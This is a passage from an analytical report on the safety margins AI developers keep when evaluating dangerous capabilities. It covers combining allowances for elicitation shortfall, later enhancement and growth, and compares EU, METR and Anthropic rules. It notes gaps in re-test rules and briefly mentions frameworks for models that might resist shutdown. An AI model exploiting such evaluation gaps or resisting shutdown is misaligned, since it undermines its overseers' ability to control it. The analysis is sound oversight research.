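If *k* is 0.5, each doubling of growth makes the enhancement 50% larger. If *k* is negative, one gain reduces the other, as when a developer trains its next model to do what a scaffold used to do.

The product term changes the expected total as well as the spread. With the amounts from the worked example and no correlation, it adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.3 doublings to the expected total of 2.7. A positive correlation between enhancement and growth adds a little more, because high values of the two then tend to occur together. So correlation does not change the expected total only when there is no interaction.

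The effect on a cautious allowance is larger:

| Total allowance (doublings) | No interaction | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Perfect correlation | 5.1 | 6.3 |

In this example, a moderate interaction changes the total about as much as moving from independence to perfect correlation. Together, they raise the total from a factor of 34 to a factor of 79. With a *k* of −0.5 and perfect correlation, the total would be 3.9 doublings, less than with no interaction and no correlation.

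Whether gains interact also depends on the scale used to measure them. A scaffold that doubles every model's time horizon interacts with growth when the horizon is measured in hours, because it adds more hours to a longer horizon, but not when it is measured in doublings, because it always adds one. An interaction that remains in doublings needs its own term unless the developer measures each gain on top of the previous one.

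### How large are the interactions in AI systems?

Most of the evidence concerns models and scaffolds, and uses percentage scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks for a shop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved one more task than Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scaffold that gave the models tools to call directly, and three more in one that showed them worked examples.

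The apparently strong interaction comes from the gap growing from one task to three. When the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet in the first scaffold with identical settings, its score rose by two tasks, from 73% to 87%, so chance could explain the whole change in the gap. The result that ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models is a little more secure, and that effect was shared across the models.

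Starace has more data, with up to 258 attempts for each combination of model and scaffold on the harder questions. In a regression on those results, the scaffold's effect varied significantly between models, regardless of how Starace treated attempts interrupted by software faults. Because the regression uses log-odds rather than percentages, limited room for higher scores is less likely to explain the variation. But the variation had no simple relationship to model strength, so it doesn't establish a single value for *k*, or even its sign.

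Some of the variation comes from how well a model and a scaffold fit together. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's agent software than in a general scaffold. Two open models from other companies, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also did better with it, by 10.6% and 8.6%, possibly because their developers had trained them to use it. The comparison used only ten scenarios. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over a simple loop with the same Opus model, so the benefit may depend heavily on the tasks.

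An average can also hide an interaction between scaffold and task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two scaffolds, but the two sets of results disagreed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold therefore solved six tasks that the other did not, and together they solved 38. An attacker who could try both, and could tell when an attempt had worked, would do much better than either score suggests. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, and a second attempt in the same scaffold would also have solved some of the tasks missed the first time.

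These interactions may still be small compared with the differences between models. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict, but the ranking of the agents stayed stable. An allowance depends on the scores rather than the ranking, so a stable ranking helps little for a developer whose model is close to a threshold.

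### Which correlations the evidence supports

The best-supported correlation is a positive one between *errors* in the estimates of shortfall and growth. A fixed token cap can make both estimates too low on tests with long tasks, where the cap limits the models. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models were still improving on one set of cybersecurity tasks as they approached the 50-million-token limit. On HealthBench, all six models had practically stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a cap at that level would hardly affect either estimate.

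JCGM recommends treating the shared cause as a separate quantity instead of guessing the correlation. Suppose that the uncertain effect of the token cap has a spread of 0.5 doublings and enters both the shortfall and the growth estimate. It then enters the total twice and contributes (2 × 0.5)² = 1.0 to the squared spread. Treating it as two independent errors would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, half as much. Once the developer counts the cap's effect separately, it no longer needs a correlation to account for the cap. The developer can also reduce the uncertainty by testing some models with a much larger cap.

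If the developer already knows that the cap makes its estimates too low, it should raise the expected amounts. Widening the spread is the wrong correction when the direction of the error is known, and changing the correlation will not fix an expected total that is too small.

The evidence on how the true values of shortfall and growth are correlated is much weaker. The effect of small token caps on newer models makes a positive correlation plausible for cybersecurity tests, but this effect concerns the level of capability, not its rate of growth. A negative correlation is even harder to defend because the results on repeated short attempts also concern level and come from only six models.

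Post-release enhancement and capability growth could plausibly rise together because stronger new models can write better scaffolds for old ones. The experiment by Qian and colleagues supports a positive correlation if the developer is unsure how fast the whole field will advance, since faster progress would raise both. It doesn't support the assumption that the strongest or fastest-improving models gain most from other people's inventions. Studies of scaffolds and teams of agents found that gains rose with model strength in some cases, fell in others and did neither in the rest.

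Neither a positive nor a negative correlation between shortfall and enhancement is justified yet. A fixed pool of hidden capability can produce a positive relation across models and a negative one when testers work harder on a single model, and neither relation covers techniques invented after the test. If a developer has counted the same technique in both allowances, it should not use a negative correlation to compensate, because that would reduce the spread of the total but leave its expected value too high.

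Setting the correlation to zero is also an assumption. Ferson and colleagues describe the belief that analysts may ignore dependence as one of the most harmful myths in risk assessment, and observe that even people who know better sometimes ignore it because they lack data. A developer without data can still calculate the total allowance for several correlations. If a model is below the threshold at correlations of both 0 and 0.5, a better estimate of the correlation may not change the decision. If it is below the threshold at 0 but above it at 0.5, as Alder is, the lack of data doesn't justify choosing 0.

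## Current margin rules and what re-testing reveals

The EU's Code of Practice, METR's example protocol and Anthropic's current policy all lack a rule for combining allowances and rely partly on repeated assessment instead. A developer that retests a model can replace some of its allowance with a measurement, and the result may change what the developer should expect of the quantities it hasn't measured yet.

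### The EU's safety margin

Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories sort each serious risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and keep a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for uncertainty in three areas:

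- sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- assessments, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations" or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- protections, which somebody might get around or switch off.

The Code puts elicitation shortfall and later improvements in the same margin, but it gives no figure for either and no rule for adding them. Its term "capability improvements" could cover both post-release enhancement and capability growth. The Code also addresses growth elsewhere, by requiring companies to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached.

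With no rule, a company could use a straight sum, a root-sum-square or a single overall figure, as long as it could justify the result. The lack of a rule therefore does not amount to assuming that the quantities are independent.

The reference to past accuracy suggests that a company could get a single figure by recording, for each earlier model, how far later capability exceeded the first test result. These totals already reflect any tendency for shortfall, enhancement and growth to be high together, so the company wouldn't need to estimate a correlation. But it would need many past models, and the old totals could mislead if its tests or its pace of progress had changed.

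CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but have to define the tiers in advance. The Code does not as explicitly require them to fix the size of the margin in advance. They have to describe the margin in a report that reaches the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. That seems to leave them some room to choose the margin after seeing the test results.

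Signatories can also skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. If the new model has a larger elicitation shortfall, it could be more capable than the earlier one despite equal scores. The Code calls for a wide enough margin in this comparison too, but again gives no figure.

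### METR's single adjustment

In its example protocol, METR makes one adjustment for "additional scaling, elicitation or other factors". It has no rule for combining separate allowances into this adjustment and doesn't state whether those allowances are independent.

The same test score can need different allowances depending on what the developer plans to do. A developer that plans to train a larger model has to consider whether it could safely possess the result, while one that plans to publish a model's weights has to consider how other people might fine-tune them.

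METR's one concrete bound is a measured horizon of one hour, with no allowances added. METR thought a model below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer scaled it up by another factor of four. It called the bound very conservative when it published the protocol in March 2024. METR has since changed how it calculates horizons, but the strongest public models are now so far above one hour that the bound is of little use for them.

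METR also expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold was in the right place. If so, correlation between the allowances matters less. In the worked example with three allowances, raising every correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases the spread of the total from 1.41 to 1.97 doublings. If the threshold has an independent spread of 2 doublings, the combined spread increases only from 2.45 to 2.81.

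### What the companies have published

Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a danger threshold, measured by how far the developer could scale the model up. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced this numerical margin in October 2024 with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect capability. It considered the science of evaluations too immature to predict the precise buffer confidently.

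Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

The July 2026 version of the policy has no numerical capability margin and no rule for combining allowances. It commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no schedule for repeating the tests behind these reports.

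One of Anthropic's thresholds is crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, research automation is a plausible reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Adding an allowance to a test score can't correct an error in the measured pace. Suppose the tests developed the same fault as AISI's low-budget tests, where shortfall grew by three eighths of a doubling for each doubling of capability. A true doubling of the pace would then be measured as an increase of only 25%, because 2 × 5/8 = 1.25.

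OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in the EU and California. It is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework that the EU's Code requires. The older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound and plans to combine inexpensive tests with less frequent, more rigorous ones. A lower bound shows the direction of the error but not its size, so a developer still has to decide how much margin to add.

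Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework in September 2025 to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. It also added protocols for models that could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree. These changes concern which dangers the company watches for and don't specify how large a margin it should keep.

Published frameworks don't fully show how companies combine allowances in practice. The EU's Code lets signatories publish summaries that leave out sensitive commercial details, while the AI Office gets fuller versions.

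### Updating one allowance after learning another

Suppose a developer tests a model again with better methods and learns its elicitation shortfall. If shortfall and enhancement are jointly normal, the expected enhancement becomes

μ_E + r × (s_E / s_S) × (S − μ_S)

where *S* is the shortfall it found, μ_S and μ_E are the shortfall and enhancement it expected beforehand, s_S and s_E are their spreads, and *r* is their correlation. The last bracket is the surprise in the result. The developer carries part of that surprise over to enhancement, and carries over more if the correlation is strong or enhancement varies a lot.

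With the invented figures from the worked example, the developer expected a shortfall of 1.0 doubling with a spread of 0.8, and an enhancement of 0.5 with a spread of 0.6. The shortfall turns out to be 2.0. The expected enhancement is then

- 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6/0.8) × (2.0 − 1.0) ≈ 0.88 if the correlation is 0.5
- 0.5 − 0.3 × (0.6/0.8) × (2.0 − 1.0) ≈ 0.28 if the correlation is −0.3.

If the correlation is zero, the estimate of enhancement stays at 0.5. The spread shrinks only slightly from 0.6, to 0.52 if the correlation is 0.5 and to 0.57 if it is −0.3, so enhancement remains quite uncertain.

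The same formula applies to growth, which the developer expected to be 1.2 doublings with a spread of 1.0. Suppose the first test gave the model a horizon of two hours and the danger threshold is 40 hours, as for Alder. The re-test raises the measured horizon to eight hours, which leaves 2.3 doublings before the threshold. The developer no longer needs an allowance for shortfall, but it still needs one for enhancement and growth together. As in the worked example, a spread is the distance from the expected amount to the 95% value, so the 95% allowance is the expected total plus its spread (1.70 + 1.17 ≈ 2.9 if the quantities are independent):

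| Correlation in every pair | Expected enhancement | Expected growth | 95% allowance for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.83 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 2.9 |
| −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 2.0 |

The model stays below the threshold only in the last row, where the developer would be relying on a negative correlation to clear a model whose first test had missed two doublings.

A re-test also lowers the total allowance on average. With a correlation of 0.5 in every pair, the allowance is 4.7 doublings above the first measurement before the re-test and 3.8 afterwards, averaged over all the shortfalls the re-test might find. If the quantities are independent, it falls only from 4.1 to 3.9. Re-testing is therefore more useful when the quantities are positively correlated, because learning the shortfall also removes some of the uncertainty about the other two.

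No re-test measures the shortfall exactly. If the random error has a spread of 0.4 doublings, the developer should assume that chance explains part of the difference between the measured and expected shortfall. Its best estimate of the shortfall is then 1.8 doublings instead of 2.0, and with a correlation of 0.5 the expected enhancement is 0.80 instead of 0.88. The re-test may also have missed some capability, in which case the developer should keep a smaller allowance for the remaining shortfall.

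### A fault in the test or ability now used up

The positive correlation applies when the developer discovers a weakness in its testing. Suppose the first test had too small a token budget, and a larger budget revealed the two missing doublings. If the developer based its estimate of enhancement on tests of older models with the same small budget, that estimate is probably too low too. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.88 makes sense until the developer can repeat those tests. The developer should then use the new results without this correction, because applying it again would correct the same error twice.

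A negative correlation is consistent with a model having a fixed amount of ability to uncover. If testers found the two doublings by spending an extra month on prompts and scaffolds, users have fewer techniques left to discover.

But a used-up pool justifies a smaller enhancement allowance only if future inventions would do the same job as the tricks already found. An invention that does something new could add as much as the earlier tricks did, or more.

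Using up one model's pool is also no reason to expect its successor to be weaker. In the example, if only enhancement has a negative correlation with shortfall and expected growth stays at 1.2 doublings, the allowance for both is 2.6 instead of 2.0, and the model no longer stays below the threshold.

A developer can check for overlap by trying a recent technique on the model with and without the fix from the re-test. If the technique adds one doubling without the fix and almost nothing with it, the two overlap. If it adds more with the fix than without it, the original fault probably reduced its effect. Testing one technique wouldn't establish a correlation across models, but it would be a better basis for choosing the correlation's sign than the convenience of the resulting allowance.

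In its elicitation guidelines, METR suggests two ways to check an evaluator's margin afterwards. Another team can try to improve the model's performance significantly, and evaluators can later compare actual performance with the projection. If developers kept both results for each model, they could see whether large shortfalls had preceded large enhancements. This would take a while, because even with ten models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

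### How often to test again

Testing more often reduces the growth an allowance has to cover. At METR's latest estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, the best models gain about 0.8 doublings in three months and 1.7 in six.

Testing more often can also make each test worse. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. It had finished its previous round three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large shortfall was low.

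Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic reassessed a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which also counts gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. The rule had separate limits for growth and enhancement, but a model could come close to both at once, so the margin had to cover their combined effect.

The EU's Code requires lighter tests at points that each company chooses, for example after a certain time or increase in computation. Companies must also update their report to the AI Office if new tools, further training or more computation during use materially change what the model can do. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months.

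That six-month rule has exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities haven't changed. A company might wrongly rely on this exception if it didn't know that outsiders had found a better scaffold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor released models and give outside evaluators access. But the six-month rule can stop applying to older models when stronger ones replace them, even though the stronger models may be able to write better scaffolds for the older ones. The company then has to notice the improvement through its monitoring.

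Repeated tests also give a developer more chances to get the result it wants. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. METR therefore asks for a statistical correction when evaluators repeat a test until the result falls below a threshold. It also worries that developers might design new tests to get a favourable result after a model crosses a threshold, and recommends that independent experts examine such changes. For elicitation, METR tells evaluators to use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold, so a weaker result with a later scaffold does not justify lowering the estimate.

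### Weights that nobody can recall

Re-testing protects people only if the developer can act on the result. Under the Code, companies may have to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are no longer acceptable. A company can do this if the model runs only on servers it controls. Once the company has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy and continue to improve it. The same is true if the weights are stolen, which METR mentions as a particular reason to allow for enhancements by outsiders.

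Suppose outsiders add 0.5 doublings to a model in an average half-year, with a spread of 0.6. A developer that re-tests a closed model every six months needs an enhancement allowance of 1.1 doublings until the next test. If it instead publishes the weights and wants the allowance to cover three years, the expected enhancement is 3.0 doublings. The allowance is then 4.5 doublings if the gains in different half-years are independent, and 6.6 if they are perfectly correlated. The margin for published weights therefore depends on how gains correlate over time, as well as on how enhancement correlates with shortfall and growth.

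Enhancement may slow within three years, as gains from fine-tuning seem to have done in Zhang and colleagues' data. But those data leave out new scaffolds and larger token budgets, so they are weak grounds for a small allowance when release is permanent.

The objection is right about enhancement of published weights, since no later test can undo the release. Testing before publication is still useful. The Code's examples of safety measures include withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in. During that period, testers and users can reveal part of the shortfall, and the developer can see how much new techniques add. The developer can then publish the weights with better estimates, or decide not to publish them.

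Later tests of published models also help developers set allowances for unreleased models and let others prepare for abilities already in circulation. Even if a model is closed, withdrawing it comes too late to prevent harm between tests and can't erase working attack code the model has already written. The allowance has to cover at least the time until the next test and the time needed to act on the result.
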